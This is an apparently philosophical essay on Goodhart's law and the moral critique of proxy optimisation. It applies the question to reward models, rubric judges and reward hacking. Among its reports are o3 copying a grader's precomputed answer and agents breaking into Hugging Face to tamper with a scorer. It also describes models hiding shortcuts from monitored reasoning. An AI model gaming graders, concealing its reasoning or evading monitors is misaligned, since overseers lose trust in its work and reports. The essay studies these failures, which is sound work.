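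Answer length in reward models is a more serious example. Gao and colleagues suggest that a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality because more informative answers tend to be both better and longer. Training then pushes the chatbot towards longer answers that are no better. Here, informativeness corresponds to Z and padding to *a*.

According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), the problem has persisted since the first uses of this training method in language models. Reward models learn from datasets of human preferences in which too many of the chosen answers are long.

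*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) measured the effect on Qwen3-8B, a small language model. A standard training method increased its average answer length on one benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. With a method that corrects for length, the average was 1,178 tokens, and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. The corrected method did about as well as the standard one or better across the paper's tests, so the extra length seems to have been mostly padding, although the benchmark is also a proxy.

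Developers can't solve this simply by treating long answers as worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes earlier work in which two ways of removing the length preference made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failure rate on questions where people wanted the longer answer. The bias can also run the other way. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that standard reward models penalized longer answers in mathematical reasoning.

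### Where the designer intervenes

Manheim and Garrabrant divide causal failure into three subtypes according to what the designer changes:

- *Shared cause*: she changes something that affects both goal and proxy. If the head raises Z to 3 in every classroom, learning rises to 3 everywhere, which is a success. But every remaining difference in scores now comes from *a*, so the scores no longer tell her anything about which class has learned more.
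- *Intermediary*: she changes something that lies between the goal and the proxy. If learning leads to good homework and good homework to high marks, she can hand out model answers to copy. The marks go up and no longer depend on learning.
- *Metric manipulation*: she sets the proxy directly, as when a teacher alters grades. Test practice that raises only *a* is a milder relative.

In the shared-cause case, the head did exactly what she should have done, and the measure still stopped working. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that causal failure doesn't require uncertainty or a mistaken picture of the causes. They give the example of a regulator who uses wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, but changes the wind by building enough of them.

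*Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* instead traces all Goodhart problems to misunderstood causal relationships. If that were right, every such failure would come from ignorance, and a critic could ask whether the designer was to blame for it. But the claim looks too strong for regressional failure. The head who halves her scores understands the whole model and still gets 1.77. To do better, she would need to know the error in each score, and then she could calculate V and wouldn't need a proxy.

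### The three tests

Both failures persist when the designer's ends are sound, because neither derivation depends on what the designer loves. Deriving U/2 requires the distributions of V and X and the fact that U is their sum, and deriving 1.77 also requires the number of methods. The causal result requires only that *a* has no effect on V. A vain head who ran the same trial would also get 1.77, and a farmer who loves his crops will not make them grow by filling the gauge.

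The reform test supports the moral critic's case a little more. A head who cares only about her school's reputation has no reason to pay for a better test. If she comes to care about learning and cuts the error variance from 1 to 0.25, the best of her hundred methods will add about 2.24 instead of 1.77. The critic can credit that gain to better priorities. She would also be quicker to drop test practice once someone showed her that it taught nothing. But a head with sound ends has already bought the best test she can, and the remaining error still reduces the gain she can expect. Until someone shows her that test practice is useless, she has as much reason to pay for it as the vain head does.

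A critic might reply that the remedy is still a virtue. Smith and Winkler describe their correction as "disciplined skepticism", which sounds a lot like humility. Humility would spare the head her disappointment. It could also improve her choice when some scores are noisier than others, but only if she knows which ones. When the errors follow bell curves of equal width, humility doesn't change which method she chooses. And humility about evidence is different from giving efficiency its proper place among other values.

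The regressional account does well on the prediction test if the designer knows the size and shape of her errors. She can then forecast the shortfall and say whether a wider search will help. But she seldom knows the shape of the tail, which is hard to learn from a small sample because the errors that matter most are so rare. The causal account can predict just as exactly which interventions will fail, but only for someone who already knows what causes what. The ranking claim uses neither kind of knowledge, so it can't distinguish the cases. Someone who knew only how a head teacher ranked learning and scores couldn't say whether her hour of old exam papers would teach any mathematics.

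## Why can harder optimisation make things worse?

When errors follow bell curves, a head teacher who tries more methods gains less than she expects, but she still gains on average. Even with the clerk's typing slips, her choice was no worse than an average method. In an *extremal failure*, she can end up worse off than when she started, because optimisation reaches unusual cases where the old link between proxy and goal no longer holds.

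A gardener who has given her tomatoes between one and five litres of water a week can predict fairly well how they would do on four and a half. If she concludes that fifty litres would be better still, she will drown them. Demski and Garrabrant compare extremal failure to this kind of guess beyond the range of past data. They warn that weak optimisation may give no sign of the problems that stronger optimisation will cause. They expect regressional failures to appear first as optimisation pressure rises, followed by causal, extremal and adversarial ones.

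### What happens to the things nobody counts

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a common way for this to happen. It describes the world as a list of features, such as the amount of diversity or well-being, and the designer wants more of each. Every feature has a minimum level and uses up limited resources. V depends on all the features, but U depends on only some of them. An optimiser then changes the world to raise U as far as the resources allow.

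Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure but well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to raise only revenue and engagement quality. In the simulation, the total value rises at first, levels off and then falls. This happens whichever two of the four features the designers choose.

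The philosopher Sven Neth sets out the proof behind this model step by step in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). Suppose the optimiser has reached the state with the highest possible U, and some feature that U leaves out is still above its minimum.

1. Lower that feature slightly. U stays the same, because it doesn't depend on that feature.
2. This frees some resources, because every feature costs something.
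3. Spend them on a feature that U does count, in a small enough amount to stay within the budget.
4. U is now higher than before, so the original state can't have had the highest possible U.

So when U is at its highest, every omitted feature must be at its minimum. The proof uses no facts about V. As Neth points out, it requires only that U increases with each feature U includes, so it also applies to a proxy that includes nothing the designer wants and was merely correlated with her goal.

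Suppose the head teacher's test covers mathematics and reading but not curiosity, which she cannot observe. Teachers need lesson time for all three. As long as some lesson time is wasted, they can use it to raise scores without harming curiosity. Once they have put all of that time to use, they can only spend more time on test material by cutting the open-ended questions.

The theorem alone doesn't establish that any of this is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves say that the final state "may not even be suboptimal". In one of Neth's examples, V is x + 2y, the proxy is y, neither x nor y can fall below zero, and x + y can't exceed 5. The optimiser ends with x = 0 and y = 5, which is also the best possible state for V, because each unit of y adds twice as much to V as a unit of x.

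### Happiness and beauty

Neth's main example has a different ending. Let x be happiness and y be beauty, which nobody can measure easily:

$$V = x + y, \qquad U = x, \qquad 2^x + 2^y \le 20, \qquad x, y \ge 0$$

Each extra unit of a feature doubles the budget that feature uses, so a mixture is best. V is highest, at about 6.64, when the budget is split equally, with 2^x = 2^y = 10 and both features at about 3.32. An optimiser that maximises only happiness, x, drives y to zero. Since 2^0 = 1, this leaves 19 of the budget for happiness, so x and V are both about 4.25.

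If the world starts at (3, 3), V falls from 6 to 4.25. If it starts at (2, 2), V rises from 4 to 4.25. The proxy, the optimiser and the final state are the same in both cases, and the second is an improvement only because V started below 4.25.

Neth makes no assumption about the route. If the optimiser gives up beauty only when it has to, the route from (3, 3) looks like this:

| Happiness (x = U) | Beauty (y) | True value (V) |
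|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

V rises at first because the starting state uses only 16 of the 20 units of budget. After that, giving up one unit of beauty adds 0.42 to happiness, giving up a second adds 0.17, and giving up a third adds 0.08. The optimiser still makes the last trade because U includes the gain of 0.08 in happiness but not the loss of 1 in beauty.

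The same kind of route from (2, 2) raises V to 6 before it falls to 4.25. A designer who compared only the start and the end would think the project had been a modest success, although it had lost most of its gain.

### When is the result worse than doing nothing?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that optimisation eventually pushes V below any given level if some omitted feature can fall far enough and a condition called *compactness* holds. Compactness means roughly that nobody can keep changing the world in one direction for ever without either running out of resources or pushing V below any given level. In Neth's example, if the floor for beauty were −10 instead of zero, happiness would end at about 4.32 and V at about −5.68.

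Neth has two objections to using this theorem as a general account of proxy failure. The floors may not be that low, and in the world that started at (2, 2) the floor of zero is what saves the day. The condition also rules out any V that has a lower limit, although a proxy can surely do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state where V is highest, at least one omitted feature is above its floor. This guarantees that maximising the proxy will miss the best possible state.
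- *Actual Balance*: some omitted feature is above its floor now, and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present one. This guarantees that maximising the proxy will eventually leave V lower than it is today.

Minimal Balance holds in the happiness example wherever the world starts. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), because no state without beauty can exceed 4.25. It fails at (2, 2), because 4.25 improves on 4.

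Neth also measures the damage in two ways. The *ideal proxy loss* is how far the result falls short of the best possible state, here about 2.40. The *actual proxy loss* is how far it falls short of the starting point, which is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2). Finding out how to pursue V directly would be worthwhile if doing so reduced value by less than 2.40.

Neth thinks Actual Balance is plausible because the present world is at least somewhat well rounded. He compares it to Chesterton's fence, the principle that nobody should take down a fence before finding out why it is there. Actual Balance seems right for many schools, but it has to be checked for each one. If a school's pupils have already lost all their curiosity, the head could probably focus only on raising test scores without making matters worse.

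The guarantees cover only where optimisation ends up, so a designer can't use them to predict how soon V will start to fall. Neth's model also leaves out opponents who exploit the proxy, and it assumes that a function can represent how good the world is, which a critic may not accept.

### The gold score rises and falls

In the best-known experiment on this pattern, from 2022, Gao and colleagues studied how well a chatbot satisfies people's real preferences as it trains against an imperfect model of them. Asking people repeatedly would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced human judgement with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The gold model compared pairs of answers, and the researchers used up to 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

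They then optimised for the proxy score in two ways. *Best-of-n* sampling has the chatbot write n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. *Reinforcement learning* trains the chatbot itself to produce more high-scoring answers. With both methods, the gold score rose at first, then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

To describe the curves, they used a distance *d*, the square root of a standard statistical measure of how far the chatbot's answers have moved from its original ones. The gold score R, which starts at zero, follows

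$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so their curves bent down less. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger chatbot gained less from the training than a smaller one, but their gold scores peaked at nearly the same distance.

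Gao and colleagues think that extremal failure mainly causes the downward bend, because regressional failure with well-behaved errors would have kept the gold score rising. They suggest that the proxy was scoring answers unlike those in its training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, it would keep rewarding length after extra length stopped helping. Heavy-tailed errors could also cause a decline, but if they are independent of the goal, they should lower the score only to its starting level, and the fitted curves eventually go below it.

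The experiment is unusually good evidence for the persistence test because the gold score fell even though there was no lesser good for anyone to rank above the goal. The researchers defined the goal as whatever the gold model scored highly, and they trained the proxy to copy that model from labels that were always correct.

Fresh feedback can delay the fall in the gold score. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the training into k rounds, with a new proxy for each, adds βd log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from four to eight. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also reports that repeated retraining slows the problem, with diminishing gains.

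### Checklists instead of reward models

The models in that experiment belonged to the GPT-3 generation. Developers now often use *rubrics*, lists of criteria that a good answer should meet, to train chatbots on open-ended questions. Another AI model, the judge, checks the chatbot's answer against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall with this method in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with a weaker judge. Every 20 steps, both this judge and a stronger "gold" judge marked the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. The two scores rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The gold score then declined while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score had fallen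 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

The researchers argue that a gold judge with a fixed bias couldn't produce this pattern, since the bias would shift the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. They also left out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no shortcut would earn a reward every time. With about half the criteria missing, the science score fell by 16.4 points instead of 21.5.

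They acknowledge that the gold judge's own errors might change as the chatbot changes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such judges, describes an experiment in which chatbots trained with reasoning judges produced answers that fooled the gold judge as well. When that happens, the gold score overstates the chatbot's quality.

Optimising an imperfect proxy doesn't always make the true score rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that always reads 10 points too high does no harm, because it still puts every answer in the right order. The paper also reports an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true score can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

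*Better Call Reward* (2026) seems to have found a case with no initial rise in accuracy. At steps 15, 30 and 45 in the training of a legal-reasoning model, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.342 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 44% to 33%. That sample is small, but the researchers also tested the model on 320 questions before and after training. Of its answers, 141 went from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

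### A complete answer that is worse

The most direct evidence about omitted features comes from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to distinguish cases where a judge wrongly decides that an answer meets a criterion from cases where the judge is right but the rubric leaves out something important.

The first fault was serious when the judge was weak. Early in training on medical questions, a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the judge had newly credited to the chatbot. By the end, the panel rejected 65%. With a strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The chatbot trained with the strong judge was still improving on HealthBench, an outside medical test that also uses rubrics, when training stopped.

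They then asked the panel to compare this chatbot's medical answers with those of the original model. The panel preferred the trained chatbot on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained chatbot's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less factually correct, 1.10 points less relevant and 2.91 points less concise. Overall quality fell by 1.02 points.

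Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics they analysed rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while only 8.6% went to checking for errors or unwanted content. They suggest this is because a rubric's author can list what a medical answer ought to mention, but not all the ways it might mislead or ramble.

Much as in the model, the features with most of the weight improved and those with little or none got worse, though not to their floors in the time available. The evidence is only correlational, since nobody has yet trained the same chatbot on rebalanced rubrics to check whether the decline goes away. All the judges were AI models, which may share some biases, such as one towards short answers.

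### One dimension made absolute

In paragraph 113 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV writes that making one dimension absolute is always a mistake. In Neth's terms, this is close to saying that Minimal Balance always holds, meaning that the best possible world never has as much as possible of one good and as little as possible of the rest. Minimal Balance can fail, as in the example where V was x + 2y and maximising y alone was right. Leo could reply that no real human good is like that. Neth also finds Minimal Balance plausible, since some of the things we can't measure surely matter.

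Leo's sentence describes the failure quite well, but it is too narrow, because the theorem holds for any proxy that leaves something out. If a designer cares about ten features and counts nine of them, the tenth still falls to its minimum. The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed had about 26 criteria per question on average, so the people who wrote them clearly cared about more than one thing.

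Optimisation can also put one feature above all others even when nobody values it that highly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells a story from OpenAI's early years, when Paul Christiano's team accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. Descriptions of wedding parties got very high scores, so the model learned to steer text towards a wedding party whatever the prompt. Probably nobody on the team valued cheerfulness above everything else a text can do, but the reward measured only sentiment, so training increased it at the expense of the rest.

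An objective can go wrong even when it rewards the end far more than the means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a simple world in which an agent can stay at a stepping stone or go on to its real goal, which brings a large reward followed by a very long wait in an ordinary state. Suppose reaching the goal gives 100 points, the wait lasts 1,000 steps, and the designer mistakenly gives the stepping stone 5 points per step. The agent averages about 0.1 points per step by pursuing the goal and 5 by staying put, so it never leaves. Augustine's travellers stopped wanting to go home because they enjoyed the journey too much, but this agent stays even though its objective rewards reaching the goal twenty times as much as a step at the stepping stone.

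A critic might answer that the designers did make one dimension absolute in the system they built, even if they didn't value it above everything else. That is a fair reading of Leo's sentence, and it makes the sentence useful advice about objectives. But it places the mistake in the design rather than in the designers' priorities. The same reward model would have produced the same weddings even if Christiano's team had cared more about relevance.

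Better priorities help in some cases. Learning how to pursue beauty along with happiness is worth up to 2.40 to a designer who cares about beauty, and nothing to one who doesn't. That difference counts in favour of the moral critique on the reform test. The recommendation example supports the critique less, because a designer who felt guilty about advertising revenue could replace it with diversity and the total would still eventually fall.

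Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell open with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then starved. They treat the wish as an incomplete statement of what he wanted. Moralists usually treat him as greedy, and a man without greed might not have made the wish, but Midas would have starved even if he had wanted the gold only to feed the poor.

### Illich's threshold

Ivan Illich (1926–2002), a Catholic priest and social critic, came closer than Leo to describing the mechanism, two years before Goodhart's remark in Sydney. Cayley recounts in *Ivan Illich* that Illich reluctantly withdrew from Church service after the Vatican banned the institute he directed in Mexico. He then turned to modern institutions such as schools and medicine, which he believed were direct descendants of the Church.

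In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), Illich proposed that human life has a "multidimensional balance" in which each dimension has a natural scale. He argued that an enterprise that outgrows this scale starts to defeat its own purpose and soon endangers society as well. *Imagination lost* (2022) illustrates the idea with cars, which are meant to increase mobility but spend hours idling in city traffic. A council that judged mobility by the number of cars would have been roughly right when the roads were empty, but wrong once they were congested.

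Illich's account does better on the persistence test than the ranking claim does. It doesn't require anyone to have started with a bad purpose, because the enterprise frustrates the end it was meant to serve. His notion of balance also resembles Neth's well-rounded world. Illich did assign some blame, and C4SS's *The Thought of Ivan Illich* quotes him on institutions that produce "paradoxical counterproductivity" under the rule of prestigious professions. But his threshold doesn't depend on that blame.

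Illich's account is weaker on prediction. He says that people must identify these scales, and a reader of his could have told Yang and colleagues to expect a peak, but not where. Gao and colleagues can't locate a peak from first principles either, because they have to run experiments to find α and β. They do show that the peak's location depends partly on the quality of the proxy, so two enterprises of the same size can have different thresholds. The legal-reasoning model seems to have got worse from the first measurements. An enterprise also doesn't have to be large to pass its threshold. Qwen3-8B is small by current standards, and its medical answers began to get worse after about 240 training steps.

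## Does gaming a measure require a bad motive?

Nobody works against the designer in Neth's world of happiness and beauty, but in an *adversarial failure*, another agent with different aims exploits her use of the proxy. Once test scores decide budgets and jobs, teachers and publishers have a reason to tie high scores to their own goals. The scores then become a worse guide to learning, even if the test was good.

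The moral critique should explain gaming better than it explains the other three mechanisms, because people who game a measure often know they are cheating.

### A publisher that knows how the head will choose

In what Manheim and Garrabrant call *adversarial misalignment*, the designer offers the other agent no reward. The agent knows which measure the designer will use and arranges the designer's options beforehand. Manheim and Garrabrant link this case to Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it.

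The model keeps the equation U = V + X for the designer's proxy. The other agent has its own aim, W, and favours options for which W × X is high. Suppose a publisher has four mathematics kits. V is how much a kit teaches compared with the average, X is how closely it happens to resemble the test, and W is the publisher's profit on it. Kits that teach more cost more to produce, so they earn less.

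| Kit | Learning (V) | Resemblance (X) | Score (U) | Profit (W) | W × X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +2 | +3 | −1 | −2 |
| B | +1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | +2 |
| C | −1 | +2 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| D | −1 | −2 | −3 | +1 | −2 |

If the head could choose from all four kits, she would buy A, which has the highest score and also teaches well. But the publisher offers her only B and C. She buys C because it scores higher, though it teaches less than average and makes the publisher money. Choosing between the two by coin toss would have given her a better result on average. An auditor who checked the publisher's rule against all four kits would find no link between W × X and profit, because the link appears only once the head chooses by score.

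*Cobra effects* begin when the designer offers a reward. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a *normal* cobra effect, in which the agent changes something that the designer had ignored or assumed would stay the same. In a *non-causal* cobra effect, the agent only searches harder among existing options. A teacher with a bonus for high scores might honestly try a hundred methods and keep the one that produced the highest scores, and her hard work would make the regressional failure worse.

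The cobra breeder knows that the officials want fewer snakes, and he would stop if he cared about his neighbours more than the bounty. The moral critique explains his behaviour, as it did that of the teachers who altered their pupils' scores.

### Surgeons who turn patients away

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began to publish death rates after heart bypass surgery. The states wanted to help patients choose and to push hospitals to improve. Schneider and Epstein (1996), in *Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care*, surveyed cardiologists and heart surgeons in Pennsylvania. They found that 63% of the surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on the most severely ill patients, and 59% of the cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients.

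Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 ordinary patients a year and two die. Five very ill patients ask for the same operation. Each has a 20% chance of dying with it and a 50% chance of dying without it. If she accepts all five, one more of her patients will die on average, and her death rate will rise from 2% to about 2.9%. If she refuses them, her rate will stay at 2%, but on average 1.5 more people will die than if she had accepted them. The published figures adjust for how ill the patients are, but that removes the temptation to refuse them only if the adjustment captures everything the surgeon can see at the bedside.

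If a surgeon refuses high-risk patients to protect her reputation, she has ranked a lesser good above a greater one, and Augustine's account of the miser fits her well. But another surgeon might refuse the same patients because she runs the only heart unit in the region and believes that one more bad year would close it. A third might refuse them because she thinks a larger hospital would give them a better chance. The published rate improves the same way in all three cases.

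Surgeons' overall figures could improve even if no surgeon reacted to being measured. If hospitals let go of the surgeons with the worst figures, a larger share of those who remain will be people who had always avoided risky patients, so the hospitals will have selected for caution even though no surgeon became more cautious.

The officials who published the figures wanted fewer deaths, but it is disputed whether the reports achieved this. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, found that the reports shifted surgery towards healthier patients and led to worse outcomes for sicker ones. Peterson and colleagues had found in 1998 that older bypass patients in New York did better after the reports, with no sign that they had lost access to surgery. If Dranove and colleagues are right, the reports harmed sicker patients despite the officials' good intentions.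 Some of the surgeons may have had disordered priorities, but the ranking claim is usually made against whoever sets the target, not the people being measured.

### Gaming without a gamer

Specification gaming in AI began to attract wide attention with *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), in which Clark and Amodei of OpenAI described an agent they had trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that an agent seeking points would also finish the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them repeatedly, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It never finished the race, but scored about 20% more on average than human players.

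The agent had learned from its game score and had no concept of a race or of cheating at one. If it can be said to have had an aim, it was the one its designers had given it.

Earlier cases from simulated evolution are even harder to describe in terms of motive. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects dozens of them. In the 1990s, Karl Sims bred virtual creatures for speed, and some grew very tall and then fell over, which moved them quickly for a moment.

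Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds in the main population kept rising anyway. The surviving organisms responded to the inputs of the test environment by not copying themselves. He then made the inputs in the two environments alike. Organisms soon evolved that sped up only some of the time, so a few passed the test by luck and copied quickly afterwards.

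Ofria deleted every organism that was fast during the test, so the only fast organisms left were those that had been slow while he measured them. A person who slowed down only when being measured would be a cunning fraud, but here random mutation and Ofria's deletions were enough to produce what looked like deceit.

This is a causal failure, because Ofria's deletions changed the relation between test speed and real speed. It isn't strictly an adversarial one, because there was no other agent with aims of its own. This matters for modern AI because researchers often can't tell from behaviour alone what a system is aiming at. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recalls an agent that earned rewards for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right rather than to look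 for the coin. The two habits look identical during training, much as a head teacher would choose the same methods whether they wanted learning or scores.

### Models that can read the scoring code

The boat agent had no information about what its designers wanted, but recent language models often do. Researchers now usually call specification gaming by these models *reward hacking*, the term Efroni (2026) uses in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*.

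In June 2025, the evaluation group METR published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, which reports tests of OpenAI's o3 model on two sets of tasks. METR found reward hacking in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) on a broad set of software tasks, and in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30%) on a set of AI research tasks. One of the research tasks was to make a program run faster. The model found the correct answer, which the grader had already computed, and returned it as its own work.

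METR thinks the rates probably differed because o3 could see the whole scoring function in the research tasks. This supports the structural account on the prediction test, since someone who knew only which tasks exposed their scoring code could have guessed which set would have the higher rate. The model and its developers were the same in both sets, so a general charge against the priorities of either can't explain why the rate was about forty times higher in one of them.

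But when METR asked o3 whether this kind of behaviour fitted the user's intentions, the model answered no ten times out of ten. So it wasn't ignorant in the way the boat agent was. It could say what the user wanted but did something else, which we would call weakness or dishonesty in a person.

The same question came up on a much larger scale in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for METR, examined the agents' written reasoning. According to a summary by Redwood Research, which employs Greenblatt, the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Some agents had other reasons, such as finding the solutions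 to specific tasks.

Those reasons sound like motives, but not all of them sound like bad ones. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that some agents volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others. Many also believed that their tasks were impossible. If a task really is impossible, every attempt that passes is a cheat, so a developer who rewarded passing would reward only cheating.

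The evidence about motives has limits. The investigators had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the hacking, and Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes them admitting that they might not have noticed if it had lied to them. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out what drives its behaviour.

METR had documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions by May 2026. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it now wants independent investigators to establish what "motives" lay behind the worst cases and how training and deployment produced them. It seems right to ask about both. An agent may have something like a motive, and that motive may explain what it did in July. But if a badly designed reward produced the motive, preventing the next incident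 requires changing the reward.

### A penalty for mentioning it

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch misconduct. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally attached to this written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the drop did not mean it was taking fewer shortcuts.

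The goal (V) was fewer shortcuts, and the penalty acted on a proxy (U), the absence of shortcuts from the written reasoning. To see how the proxy could improve so much faster than the goal, suppose half of a model's answers are honest work, 40% use a shortcut and mention it, and 10% use one without mentioning it. Each round of training halves the number of answers that use a shortcut and mention it, and leaves the other answers unchanged.

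| | Honest work | Open shortcuts | Silent shortcuts | Silent share of all shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| After one round | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% | 33% |
| After two rounds | 71.4% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 50% |

Although nothing in the training favours silent shortcuts over honest work, they become more common because they escape the penalty, just as the organisms that paused during Ofria's test escaped deletion. Shortcuts as a whole become rarer in this example, but they could become more common if they earned higher marks than honest work. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a formal framework for measuring pressures of this kind, which Apollo's researchers have tested in several training pipelines.

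Models can also fail to mention a trick without any such penalty. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes models trained in environments where choosing a wrong answer earned points. The models learned to choose those answers in more than 99% of trials, but in most of the environments they mentioned the trick less than 2% of the time. Google's figures suggest that a penalty can make such omissions much more common.

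The engineers at Google wanted fewer shortcuts, which is clearly a good goal. The run still went wrong because the penalty applied to the model's words. A team that cared even more about honesty but made the same mistake would have trained the same habit into its model, and might have done so faster with a larger penalty.

Google's remedy is to train its models without penalising what they write in their reasoning. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a related passage from Google's safety report, in which the company says it avoids training directly against its monitors so that the reasoning stays useful for monitoring.

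### Repairs that leave everyone's priorities alone

In the reform test, we look at what happens to a failure when people correct their ranking of goods. We can also look at what happens when they keep the ranking and change only the technique. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported an experiment of roughly this kind in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

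The agents won by finding better ways to train the models. It would be odd to say they won because they loved honesty more than the humans did. If disordered priorities kept these failures going, technical changes alone shouldn't have helped much.

There are two reasons not to overstate this. Researchers could already measure all ten failures, and an agent that works to lower a measure of deception may lower the measure more than the deception, as Google's penalty did. Also, somebody at Anthropic had to want less deception before anyone would set agents to work on it, so the moral critic can claim some credit for the decision to look for a repair, though not for the repair itself.

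Differences among commercial models suggest the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from a benchmark by the security start-up Gray Swan, which gives models a chance to cheat in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time. Models from several other companies, including Nvidia, Google DeepMind and Moonshot, cheated at least 10% of the time. These developers all face commercial pressure, yet their models' rates differ more than tenfold. Some developers could have better methods, or some could care more, and the benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations.

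### Did the models learn to cheat from us?

The critic's best reply is that the bad motive was already in the training text. Language models learn from human writing, much of it by or about people who lie, cheat and flatter. Driscoll (2025), writing in Premier Christianity, calls early chatbots a mirror of total depravity, the doctrine that sin affects every part of human nature. Microsoft's Tay was producing Nazi messages within 16 hours, and its successor Sydney threatened users. Driscoll points out that the AI scientist Yann LeCun and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had predicted that AI systems would not have such human failings unless somebody built them in. On this view, developers unintentionally built those failings in by training on human writing.

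There is good evidence that the text a model is trained on can affect whether it games a measure. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack but contained no examples of it. Depending on the documents, the models then hacked more or less than before, although the researchers call the work preliminary. Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) suggests that Claude is something like a character in a story that the AI generates, in which case the kinds of characters in its training text would matter a great deal. Such text can apparently lead to good behaviour too. In a test that Mowshowitz describes, Gemini 4 Argon decided against sabotage because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper".

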